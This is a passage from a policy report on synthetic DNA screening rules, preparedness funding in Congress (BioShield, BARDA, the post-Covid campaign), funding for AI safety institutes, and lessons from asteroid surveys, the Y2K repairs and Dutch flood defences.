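Suppliers and scientists worry about the cost of screening more than the public should. Most orders raise no alarm, and suppliers can use free screening software from SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, or from the non-profit IBBIS. S. 3741 would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let universities with good records use a faster process. But experts still have to investigate the alarms. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who supports the policy, expects it to give universities' biosafety officers a huge amount of extra work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*.

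Some researchers argue that screening is largely for show because universities already supervise dangerous research, Epstein and colleagues report. That argument is reasonable for supervised scientists, but it is weak for the customers screening is aimed at, such as a stranger with a credit card. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a more limited criticism. She points out that biologists can modify natural DNA without ordering it, and that the new policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She considers screening one necessary tool among many and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Gronvall resisted stricter oversight in 2010, when she thought a government database would be too slow to keep up, but by 2021 she was testifying for Maryland's bill to make screening mandatory.

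American rules also formally apply only in the United States, but Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers will screen to keep American buyers, who account for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases. They think a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. NSTM-6 covers only federally funded buyers. If they placed 75% of American orders, it would directly reach about 23% to 30% of the world's orders, and probably fewer because of the drug companies. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they follow its rules, but neither China nor India has a national screening policy.

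Established suppliers might use the rules to keep out small competitors. Twist and Ginkgo, two well-known American companies, have endorsed screening bills, and a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins suggest public NIST standards and independent screening services, so that a new supplier can hire a screener instead of building its own system. They also propose tax incentives to help those services grow. That could work, but it would create another industry with a financial interest in keeping the mandate, even if screening is no longer the best use of the money.

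The most serious objection is that the rules may become outdated too quickly. The 2010 guidance stood for 13 years while the technology changed, and even the Senate bill's two-year reviews may be too slow. The day after the White House announcement, Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, called the policy a big step. But they wrote that technical advances over the previous six months had forced them to change their strategy, and that screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped. They work for Sentinel Bio, which has funded the campaign for screening, so their doubts are more credible. A partial remedy is to have NIST test what a screener can detect instead of fixing a list of sequences in the rule. NIST could then make the tests harder without waiting for the White House or Congress.

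This depends on NIST having enough staff. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, told Science that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. If NIST can't verify enough screeners by October 2027, the government will have to delay the rule or leave scientists with very few suppliers.

### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

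Other governments have chosen different ways to make suppliers screen, with different results.

| | What it requires | Enforcement | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening of orders and customers, voluntarily | None comparable to the US funding condition | Guidance published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits, and fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
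| New Zealand | Screening by private suppliers, with details left to regulators | Left to regulators | Bill stalled |

The EU proposal is the strictest. It would cover privately funded buyers from the start, and a supplier with $500 million in annual revenue could be fined up to $25 million, about 33 times the maximum for a company under S. 3741. New Zealand put its screening rule in a wider bill on gene technology, and Mehta and Hopkins report that the bill stalled over its controversial provisions on genetically modified organisms. A campaign that attaches a popular measure to a bigger bill therefore risks losing the measure to disputes over the rest of the bill.

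### What AI standards can borrow

AI campaigners can seek the same shift that happened in DNA screening, from relying on companies' statements to testing them independently. American officials relied for years on DNA suppliers' statements before assigning NIST to check them, and California's frontier AI law still relies mostly on what developers publish about themselves. The DNA industry's early code also helped, because by the time officials wanted a mandate, nobody could claim that screening was impossible. Audits under the White House Accord could do the same for AI if the companies take them seriously.

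Funding conditions would work less well for AI, because the government pays for most life sciences research but AI developers sell mainly to businesses and consumers. If federal contracts made up 5% of a developer's sales, the developer would accept a safety condition on those contracts only if complying cost less than 5% of its profit. An outside audit might cost less than that, but holding back a new model for six months while rivals released theirs would cost more.

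DNA screening is also easier to ask for than AI safety testing. A supplier checks each order against a list of known dangers and loses almost no sales by refusing the rare bad one. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a new AI model might do, and a developer that fails a safety test may have to withhold its main product. A DNA supplier decides on each order separately, but a developer can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

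The slow pace of DNA screening policy is the hardest part for AI policy to copy safely. Screening took almost 21 years to go from an expert recommendation to a rule in full force, and for most of that time the technology was too difficult for many people to misuse. AI developers, by contrast, now release new models every few months.

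## How preparedness money is won and kept

Congress decides most preparedness spending one year at a time, including whether to fund NIST's work verifying DNA screening. A campaign that wins money this year must win it again next year, when the public may be worrying about something else. Health officials complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which an outbreak frightens legislators into approving large emergency funding and regular budgets then shrink until the next outbreak.

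### Emergency payments and regular budgets

The panic is easy to document.

| Emergency | What the president asked for | What Congress gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Almost $6 billion for medicines against bioterrorism | $5.6 billion in 2003, to last ten years |
| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion in two payments within eight months |
| Swine flu, 2009 | $1.5 billion at first, then more | $7.7 billion within two months |
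| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion within six weeks |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion after more than seven months |

Congress can act on a threat that has killed few people. The anthrax letters killed five, and in 2005 bird flu had killed about 60, all in Asia. President George W. Bush had read a history of the 1918 flu that summer, and Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed his administration, so both he and Congress wanted to look prepared. The bird flu plan would have bought vaccine for 20 million people and paid companies to modernise how they made it. Congress approved 86% of the money requested even though no pandemic had started, which is about as well as preparedness funding has ever done in Washington.

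The wait for Zika money shows the drawback of relying on emergencies to secure funding. While Congress argued, the administration used more than $500 million of the remaining Ebola money to keep its Zika response going.

The neglect is less uniform. The next table gives regular budgets in millions of dollars. The 2014 figures in the last two columns come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The bottom two rows come from the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* for ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

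| Budget year | Preparing hospitals | BARDA (develops vaccines and drugs) | Project BioShield (buys them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 515 | Did not exist | 560 (a tenth of its ten-year fund) |
| 2014 | 255 | 415 | 255 |
| 2020 | 276 | 562 | 735 |
| 2026 | 307 | 1,050 | 850 |
| 2027, as the president requested | 30 | 654 | 725 |

Preparedness money for hospitals halved between 2004 and 2014 and never recovered. Allowing for inflation, it is now about two-thirds below its 2004 level. BARDA's budget, by contrast, more than doubled between 2014 and 2026, and it grew even in quiet years such as 2018 and 2019.

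A likely reason is that drug companies have more to lose from a cut than hospitals do. Split among the American Hospital Association's roughly 5,000 hospitals and other members, $307 million is about $61,000 each, hardly enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. SIGA Technologies, a small drug company, had a single BioShield contract worth $433 million. Companies like SIGA have a strong reason to defend the budget, and they have a standing coalition, the Alliance for Biosecurity, which is asking for $1.4 billion for BARDA and $1.0 billion for BioShield for 2027. Lobbying doesn't explain all of BARDA's growth, since Ebola and Covid-19 also helped it, but both outbreaks strained hospitals too.

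### Project BioShield and its ten-year reserve

Drug companies had little reason to make an anthrax or smallpox treatment after 2001, because such a product can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and its only large customer is the government. Congress tried to fix this with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which lets the health secretary sign a contract for a product that is up to ten years from completion (the limit was eight years until 2013). The contract fixes the quantity and the price, so a company can show its investors what success would be worth. The government may pay up to half the price as the company meets agreed milestones, and it pays the rest on delivery.

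Congress also appropriated $5.593 billion in advance for purchases from 2004 to 2013, so that companies wouldn't have to trust later Congresses to provide the money.

BioShield's first big contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. VaxGen missed a milestone, and the department ended the contract in December 2006. The company kept only about $2 million, for security upgrades the department had required, although people often cite the case as a BioShield scandal. The contract left the financial risk with the seller, as a purchase guarantee should, but the government lost two years and still had no new vaccine.

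VaxGen's failure showed that the design left small companies at risk of running out of cash long before delivery, however good the price at the end. In 2006 the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay companies during the expensive middle years of development. BARDA also took over the BioShield contracts.

Congress then paid for BARDA mostly out of the BioShield reserve. By 2013 it had taken $2.291 billion, or 41% of the reserve, for other purposes. The large transfers began in 2009, long after the anthrax letters. Of the money taken, $1.825 billion went to BARDA to develop the same kinds of products, $304 million to basic research on infectious disease and $137 million to pandemic flu. Congress cancelled only $25 million outright, or 0.4% of the original fund. The reserve therefore kept money in biosecurity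 for ten years. It also let Congress avoid finding new money for BARDA, and companies that had counted on $5.6 billion of purchases got $3.3 billion.

When the reserve ran out, Congress switched BioShield to yearly appropriations. In 2013 it had authorized an average of $560 million a year for the next five years, but it provided $255 million in the first year.

### What the money bought

BioShield's $3.3 billion bought 11 products, and one later proved useful in an outbreak nobody had planned for. The government had spent $652 million on 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, meant for people who can't safely take the older one. The same vaccine protects against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, which spread through American cities in 2022. By then nearly all the stockpiled doses had expired, leaving the country with only a few thousand usable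 ones on hand. Health workers eventually gave more than a million doses, but they had to ration them in the first weeks, when they would have done the most good. The ten-year reserve had paid for the vaccine, but the government hadn't set aside enough money to keep replacing it.

The government handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never properly replaced them, so hospitals ran short in the spring of 2020.

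BARDA's earlier spending on vaccine capacity had mixed results during Covid-19. In 2016, during the Zika outbreak, BARDA awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for making part of a virus. Moderna used the same technology for Covid-19 and shipped doses for the first human trial about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. BARDA's staff also knew how to write large vaccine contracts, and they handled most of the government's Covid-19 vaccine purchases. But BARDA had also paid since 2012 to keep a Baltimore factory ready for a pandemic. Its operator, Emergent BioSolutions, contaminated a batch of Covid-19 vaccine there in 2021, and congressional investigators later put the total loss from quality failures at nearly 400 million doses.

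This evidence isn't enough to calculate a return per dollar. Moderna had other backers and might have been ready anyway, and the government spent far more on vaccines in 2020 than it had spent preparing for them. The earlier money probably saved some months, when Covid-19 was killing thousands of people and costing many billions of dollars each month.

Critics of BioShield have a stronger case about its priorities than about fraud or failure. Anthrax took 44% of the program's spending in its first decade, although it doesn't spread from person to person. One anthrax treatment, raxibacumab, cost $530 million for 125,000 doses, or $4,240 a dose. BioShield may buy products only for threats that the Department of Homeland Security has judged serious enough to affect national security, and in 2014 that list included cyanide and smallpox but not pandemic flu. The companies that sell these products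 have reason to keep the list as it is. The Congressional Research Service observed that the absence of an attack since 2001 makes it hard to say how much safer the purchases made anyone. A legislator could take that absence as a reason to stop paying.

### The campaign after Covid-19

A small outbreak had brought in $6 billion, so Covid-19 should have brought in far more. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of a huge spending package.

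The best-funded campaign for the $30 billion for pandemic preparedness came from Guarding Against Pandemics. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, ran the group, and his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for it. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, records that it began by spending at least $128,000 on advertising, but its main method was quiet lobbying. The journalist Lee Harris explained the reasoning in The American Prospect that September. Few people had made pandemic preparedness part of their political identity, and Sam Bankman-Fried thought this was an advantage because an issue that divided the parties would stall. The $30 billion was also under 1% of the package and might pass unnoticed.

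Harris also set out the objection that a small item without a public constituency is the first to go when leaders have to cut a bill to a fixed size. No group would fight for vaccine factories the way older Americans' groups would fight for dental benefits. Some left-wing organisers told her that the issue was best left to moderates. Twenty Democrats signed a request for the full $30 billion, but Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate's budget committee and had argued for flu preparedness in 2005, didn't sign.

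The objection proved right. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reports that the figure fell from $30 billion to a $15 billion "down payment" in September and then to $10 billion. Other counts differ because they cover different spending. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) put public health and preparedness together at $51.8 billion in the first version, while Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* found only $2.7 billion for pandemics in a later one. A coalition of laboratories, biotechnology companies, Covid survivors and health departments asked the Senate for at least $16 billion in a letter reproduced in the Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion*.

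Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, rejected the whole package that December, so even a perfect campaign would have won no money that year. July 2022 was a better test of what campaigning could achieve, because Manchin then agreed to a smaller package. Slow Boring's *We need to try harder to prevent the next pandemic* had put the climate programmes in the earlier bill at $550 billion. About $370 billion of climate spending survived into the new law, while pandemic preparedness got nothing. Climate campaigners had spent years building a movement, and companies stood to collect the tax credits. President Biden also asked for about $88 billion over five years for preparedness in 2022, but Congress ignored the request.

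Guarding Against Pandemics didn't last much longer. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Gabe Bankman-Fried left the group, and it lost its funding. A jury convicted his brother Sam of fraud the following year, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The defeat came before FTX's collapse, but the collapse left the cause without its richest backer and embarrassed politicians who had taken his money. A super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried funded had also spent more than $10 million in spring 2022 on Carrick Flynn, a House candidate in Oregon who campaigned on pandemic prevention and lost his primary badly.

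One proposal did pass in December 2022, when Congress attached the PREVENT Pandemics Act to its yearly spending bill. The act reorganized agencies and created a White House pandemic office, but it was an authorization and did not include the large sums the campaign had wanted.

### Where things stand in 2026

The 2006 preparedness act has lapsed. Many of its provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress temporarily extended several of them to 30 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2025). Congress had renewed the act routinely in 2013 and 2019. In 2023 a House committee passed the renewal on party lines because, the American Hospital Association reported, Democrats also wanted it to deal with drug shortages. That November more than 100 organisations asked for a five-year renewal but did not get it (American Hospital Association,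 *AHA, others urge Congress to reauthorize health care preparedness law*). The act was still lapsed in March 2026, when *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization* (Reiling, 2026) marked its anniversary. By then Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had begun another attempt with a Republican colleague, Neal Dunn, and asked hospitals and others for advice. The American Hospital Association (2026) sent its comments in February.

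The lapse didn't stop the funding. Congress can fund a programme whose authorization has expired, and it spends hundreds of billions of dollars this way every year. BARDA's budget rose from $1.015 billion in 2025 to $1.05 billion in 2026 even though the act had expired. Some legal powers did end, including a programme that gave companies that developed new biodefense drugs a valuable right to faster review of another product. But for a campaign with limited time, the committees that write the spending bills matter more than renewing the act.

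The president's 2027 budget would cut BARDA by $396 million. About $105 million of that only moves salaries to another account, so the real cut is closer to $290 million, or 28%. The budget would also end the main grants for hospital preparedness and a reserve corps of more than 260,000 medical volunteers. Congress seems unlikely to agree to all of these cuts. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee proposed $105 million more for medical countermeasures. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health bill on 16 November, more than six weeks into the budget year it covers.

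ASPR has argued both for the president's budget request and for far more money. In ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), its acting head presented the president's request as direct support for the agency's mission. In July the agency published a second budget based on its own professional judgement. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that this budget came to $53.5 billion over three years across the health agencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. BARDA alone would get $13.7 billion in 2027, about 21 times what the president had requested in BARDA's own budget line (the two documents count BARDA's money differently, but not by enough to explain the gap). Agencies know that nobody will pay such a bill, so it is a poor guide to what they need. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supply at the Council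 on Foreign Relations, made the more useful criticism that the budget contains no coherent plan, so Congress can't tell from it what to fund first if it provides only part of the money.

Protecting an agency's total budget doesn't protect each project it funds. In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects at BARDA worth nearly $500 million. He argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and said the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. Most vaccine scientists disagreed, since mRNA is the fastest known way to make a vaccine against a new virus and mRNA vaccines had greatly reduced deaths from Covid-19. Congress had kept BARDA's total budget intact, and none of the budget designs discussed below would have stopped him. Only a law naming the technology could have stopped him, but such a law would also prevent officials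 from switching to a better technology if one came along.

The international effort has a similar weakness. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries detect outbreaks, train staff and run laboratories. Its founders worked from an estimate that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in outside help. The fund initially raised about $2 billion. In its first round, countries applied for more than $2.5 billion and it awarded $338 million. In 2024 it sought another $2 billion. By that October donors had pledged about half, but around two-thirds of the pledged money was from the United States and depended on Congress. Voters in donor countries benefit when a laboratory abroad catches an outbreak early, but few will ever know, so the fund faces a worse version of the problem Healy and Malhotra found with levees.

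### Which budget designs survive lost attention

Legislators can provide money in ways that don't need a fresh victory every year. Each has a record.

| Design | Example | What happened when attention faded |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Hospital preparedness | Fell by half in ten years |
| Multi-year reserve | BioShield, 2004–2013 | Lasted, but Congress moved 41% to other uses |
| Mandatory spending, which continues until a law stops it | Prevention and Public Health Fund, 2010 | Congress cut $6.25 billion two years later |
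| Dedicated levy | Tax on oil and chemicals to clean up toxic sites, 1980 | Lapsed in 1995, and Congress restored it from 2021 |
| Purchase guarantee | BioShield contracts | Signed contracts held, but only for products a company could deliver |

Mandatory spending seems the safest kind because it continues unless Congress acts, but Congress can still cut it. The Prevention and Public Health Fund, part of President Obama's health law, was supposed to provide $2 billion a year permanently. In 2012 Congress took money from it to maintain doctors' fees under Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. The Vaccines for Children programme, also mandatory, was created after a measles epidemic and has bought vaccines for about half of American children since 1994. Congress has left it intact, probably because cuts would leave identifiable families and paediatricians to pay for the vaccines.

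A levy spares legislators the yearly choice between preparedness and something more popular, but those who pay it will lobby to end it. It works better when they get something they value in return. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees to review their products, and these now supply nearly half of the agency's budget. Companies support the fees because they want fast reviews. Congress also barred the agency from collecting the fees if Congress's own contribution falls below a set level, so a cut below that level would deprive the industry of the reviewers it pays for. Dutch water authorities also have a dedicated source of money, since they levy their own taxes for flood defence. The drawback of industry fees is that an agency may come to treat the companies that fund it as customers.

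The less a company trusts a purchase guarantee, the higher the price it needs. Suppose a company must spend $300 million on a vaccine with a 70% chance of working. If the money is already in a reserve and the company is 95% sure of being paid, it breaks even at a price of about $450 million (300 ÷ 0.7 ÷ 0.95). If the money depends on a future Congress and the company sees only a 50% chance of being paid, it needs about $860 million. Taxpayers would spend $300 million on average either way, because half the time Congress would pay nothing, but without the reserve they would get a stockpile about half as often.

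### The same $400 million, spent four ways

A hypothetical vaccine factory costs $40 million a year to keep staffed and licensed. If it gets less in any year, it closes permanently. Congress provides $400 million over ten years in every case, so the cases differ only in how the funding is designed.

If Congress funded preparedness annually, in a cycle of panic and neglect, it might provide $100 million in each of the first two years, $60 million in the third and $20 million in each of the remaining seven. With a ten-year reserve, it would provide the full $400 million at the start.

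| Design | Years the factory is ready |
|---|---|
| Annual funding that expires at the end of each year | 3 |
| Annual funding that the agency may keep until it spends it | 10 |
| Ten-year reserve | 10 |
| Ten-year reserve from which Congress takes 41% at the start | Nearly 6 |

In the first row, the agency has $140 million more than it needs in the early years and can't save it. It will probably spend the surplus on equipment it can't afford to maintain, which is roughly what happened with smallpox vaccine and masks. In the second row, it saves the $140 million, which exactly covers the $20 million shortfall in each of the seven lean years.

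The example's numbers are invented, so a real case would be less tidy, and Congress might take back $140 million that it saw sitting unspent. Still, asking to keep unspent money is a much smaller request than asking for a ten-year reserve, and legislators agree to it fairly often. Congress made BioShield's 2014 money available until spent, and did the same for $280 million of the $308 million for pandemic flu in 2026. Despite its cuts, the president's 2027 budget proposes this change for a programme to make essential medicines in the United States. A campaign that can't get a bigger budget could ask for this short change in wording.

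Defenders of annual funding reasonably argue that yearly votes let Congress stop paying for things that don't work, and that the armed forces and NASA manage long projects this way. But both, unlike most preparedness programmes, have contractors and employees in a great many districts, which protects their budgets between crises.

### Paying for AI safety institutes

Governments began funding offices to test advanced AI in 2023, and the British and American ones have fared very differently.

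Britain first put £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and is now the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak's government found the money within existing budgets and didn't need a new law. It also promised to hold the institute's yearly funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute survived a change of government in 2024 and has since given its budget as £66 million a year. The funding promise isn't binding, and a chancellor looking for savings could break it. But British departments get spending plans that cover several years, so the institute doesn't have to win its budget again every year.

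The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Its money comes from a line in the explanatory statement that accompanies a yearly spending bill. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the 2026 line, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI much less without going against the instruction. The British institute has about eight times that maximum at current exchange rates, although the British economy is roughly an eighth the size of the American one.

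CAISI's budget may grow from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 under a NIST plan from June, even though the president's request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. NIST justified the increase by the need to spread American AI abroad and stay ahead of foreign competitors, and did not mention catastrophic risk. This argument is probably the most likely to persuade this administration, though an office funded to promote an industry may hesitate to report bad news about it. The same month, a House committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the office harder to abolish, but as BioShield showed, authorizing money does not guarantee a budget.

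More money wouldn't solve all of CAISI's problems. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as tiny and without a permanent leader, and said that it had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House. If outsiders can't see the test results, voters and legislators can't judge whether CAISI is worth the $28 million, and few people will defend it when someone proposes to cut it.

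Fees on developers, like those that drug companies pay, could provide steadier funding for the office that tests their models. Split equally among seven large developers, $28 million would come to $4 million each, or at most 0.8% of revenue for a company above California's $500 million threshold. Developers might accept the fees in return for prompt testing that customers trusted. Because developers would be funding the office that tests their models, Congress would need to make the fees compulsory and prevent companies from choosing their examiners.

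## Which past efforts against rare or future dangers worked

Congress tends to cut preparedness funding after an emergency, but governments have sometimes worked against a danger for decades, or helped remove one before it did much harm. American astronomers have searched for dangerous asteroids since the 1990s. Companies and governments fixed date errors in their computers before the year 2000. The Dutch have kept out the sea since a disastrous flood in 1953. These efforts differ in who wanted them, who paid, and how good the evidence is that they were needed.

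### The search for asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then tried to work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth. An asteroid 1 km across hits roughly every 500,000 years, and the dust it throws up could ruin harvests around the world. In 1992 scientists working for NASA proposed a network of telescopes to find such objects, but Congress didn't fund it.

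In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year earlier, so telescopes around the world were watching. That month a House committee told NASA to plan a search. The firm goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across within ten years dates from 1998. (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* gives that date, but NASA's inspector general, quoted in International Business Times' *NASA Inspector General Slams Near-Earth Object Program*, dates the mandate to 1994.) The comet harmed nobody, but it made an impact easy to imagine when scientists already had a proposal, which fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

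Astronomers don't know how many large asteroids exist, but they can estimate the total from repeat sightings and use it to check progress toward a goal of finding 90% of them. If a new survey picks up 100 large asteroids and 95 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. This completeness estimate is too high if the missing asteroids are hard for any telescope to see.

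NASA reached 90% around 2011, about three years late, and 95% by 2014, according to Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014). The search was also cheap. SpaceNews reported in January 2010 that NASA was spending $4 million a year on asteroid surveys.

If a 1 km asteroid hits Earth every 500,000 years on average, the chance of a hit in the next century is 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have found 95% of asteroids that size, and none of those will hit in that time, so the remaining chance is about 1 in 100,000. The search lowered the estimated risk without moving any asteroid, and it would have given people decades of warning if one had been on course to hit Earth.

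In December 2005, Congress set NASA the much harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across within 15 years. Asteroids of this size could destroy a large city. A 140-metre asteroid reflects about one-fiftieth as much light as a 1 km one at the same distance, and there are about 25 times as many of them. More than four years later, the federal government still hadn't funded the new search, according to a National Research Council finding reproduced by NOIRLab.

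NASA's planetary defence budget rose tenfold over five years, to about $40 million in 2014, according to Physics Today. About half of that rise came before February 2013, when an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. By 2019 the budget was about $150 million, including money for a mission that crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

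More money did not produce quick results. In 2014 the inspector general complained that one executive was running a loose collection of projects without milestones. The best tool, an infrared telescope in space, also takes years to build. *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (Dreier, 2020) reported that as the deadline arrived in December 2020, NASA postponed a decision on building the telescope, citing budget reasons that it did not explain. Two years later NASA committed to launching it by June 2028, at a cost of about $1.2 billion.

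NASA had found only about 40% of the estimated 25,000 asteroids by the deadline. It discovered 548 in 2020, according to Fast and Johnson's *PDCO Update* (2023). At that rate, finding the remaining 12,500 or so would take another 23 years, and probably longer, because the easiest asteroids to find are found first. Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection satellite* reported that NASA did not expect to reach the goal before 2034, even with a space telescope.

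Nobody was penalized for missing the deadline. The law, as Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) reproduces it, makes 90% a "goal" for the survey. But for 15 years advocates could point to a number and a date, and inspectors could measure NASA against them. That probably helped win the telescope, though it can't have been the only reason.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension, reject a credit card or shut down. Programmers had warned about this for years. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York asked for a study in 1996 and urged President Clinton to appoint someone to direct the federal repairs.

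The Senate set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in April 1998, less than 21 months before January 1, 2000. The committee could not send bills to the floor, but it held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, according to its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). It believed the letters helped move the problem from technicians to top management. That would have been useful, because in early 1999 the committee was still complaining, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, that corporate boards considered the matter purely technical.

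Outside heavily regulated industries such as banking, the government mostly tried to get companies to share information, and didn't tell them how to fix their computers. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded public companies that the rules against misleading investors covered their readiness for the year 2000, and took action against brokers who failed to report theirs.

Companies feared that anything they published about their Y2K readiness would later help someone sue them. An October 1998 law therefore limited their liability for disclosures made in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, gave companies up to 90 days to respond to a complaint and fix the fault before a customer could sue, and capped some damages. Consumer groups and trial lawyers reasonably objected that this protected companies that had sold faulty products, but the second law's protections were temporary and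 covered only failures before 2003.

The Commerce Department estimated that the repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States, while the consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Estimates for the world ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. The federal government spent about $8.3 billion on its own computers. Private companies paid most of the rest, because they would lose business if their systems failed.

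January 1, 2000 passed with hundreds of reported computer faults but no serious disruption. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, Medicare payments were late, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time.

It is unclear whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or whether none would have happened anyway. Countries such as Italy and Russia spent less per person than the United States and also had few failures. In 1999 the committee expected the worst effects to be abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, but that forecast was wrong. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that organisations could have left most systems alone and repaired the few that failed.

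The committee offered several explanations for the good results abroad:

- Late starters used tools and experience that American companies had already paid for, and they did more repairs in the last two months than outsiders noticed.
- Multinational companies fixed their own foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare.
- Less automated countries could switch to manual operation.
- Some countries simply turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

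Countries also had more Y2K failures than they admitted. Thirty-two, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international centre collecting them, although reliable news services had found many. Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that some people were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

These explanations are plausible, but the committee was judging its own work when it concluded that the spending was necessary. Its report also contains good evidence that people overestimated part of the danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

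Testers found real Y2K faults in banking, billing and other software, so doing nothing would have been reckless. It is less clear whether the last $20 billion or $50 billion was worth spending. For banks, power companies and telephone networks it probably was, because a failure in one could have stopped many others. For a small firm that could survive a day without its computer, fixing faults after they appeared would often have been cheaper. Some of the money also bought equipment that companies would have needed within a few years, so the true cost was lower than the reported totals.

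### Dutch flood protection

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands. It killed 1,836 people and did damage worth 5% of national income, according to *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017). A skipper steered his ship into a breach in another dike, which may have saved Rotterdam and The Hague.

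A government engineer, Johan van Veen, had warned that the dikes were too low. He and his team had been planning since the 1930s to close off the river mouths with dams. The war and then the cost of rebuilding the country had stopped those plans. After the flood, the government appointed a Delta Commission, and within a year builders had started the first barrier.

The Delta Works took until 1997 to finish and cost about €5 billion, five times the original estimate. Most of the overrun came about because the government changed its plan for the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal inlet. Environmentalists and the fishing industry objected to closing it, so the government built movable gates that shut only in storms.

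The commission also asked how safe a dike should be. Engineers had always built to the highest flood on record plus a margin. David van Dantzig, a mathematician on the commission, instead looked for the height at which the last centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents. In its simplest form, his formula is:

best yearly chance of flooding = I × B × r ÷ D

TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* gives the commission's figures for South Holland:

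- I, the cost of raising the dikes by one metre, was 40.1 million guilders.
- B, which measures how quickly high water becomes rarer with height, was 0.33 metres. This means that a level 76 cm higher is ten times less likely.
- r, the yearly rate at which future damage counts for less, was 1.5% after allowing for growth.
- D, the damage from a flood, was 24.2 billion guilders.

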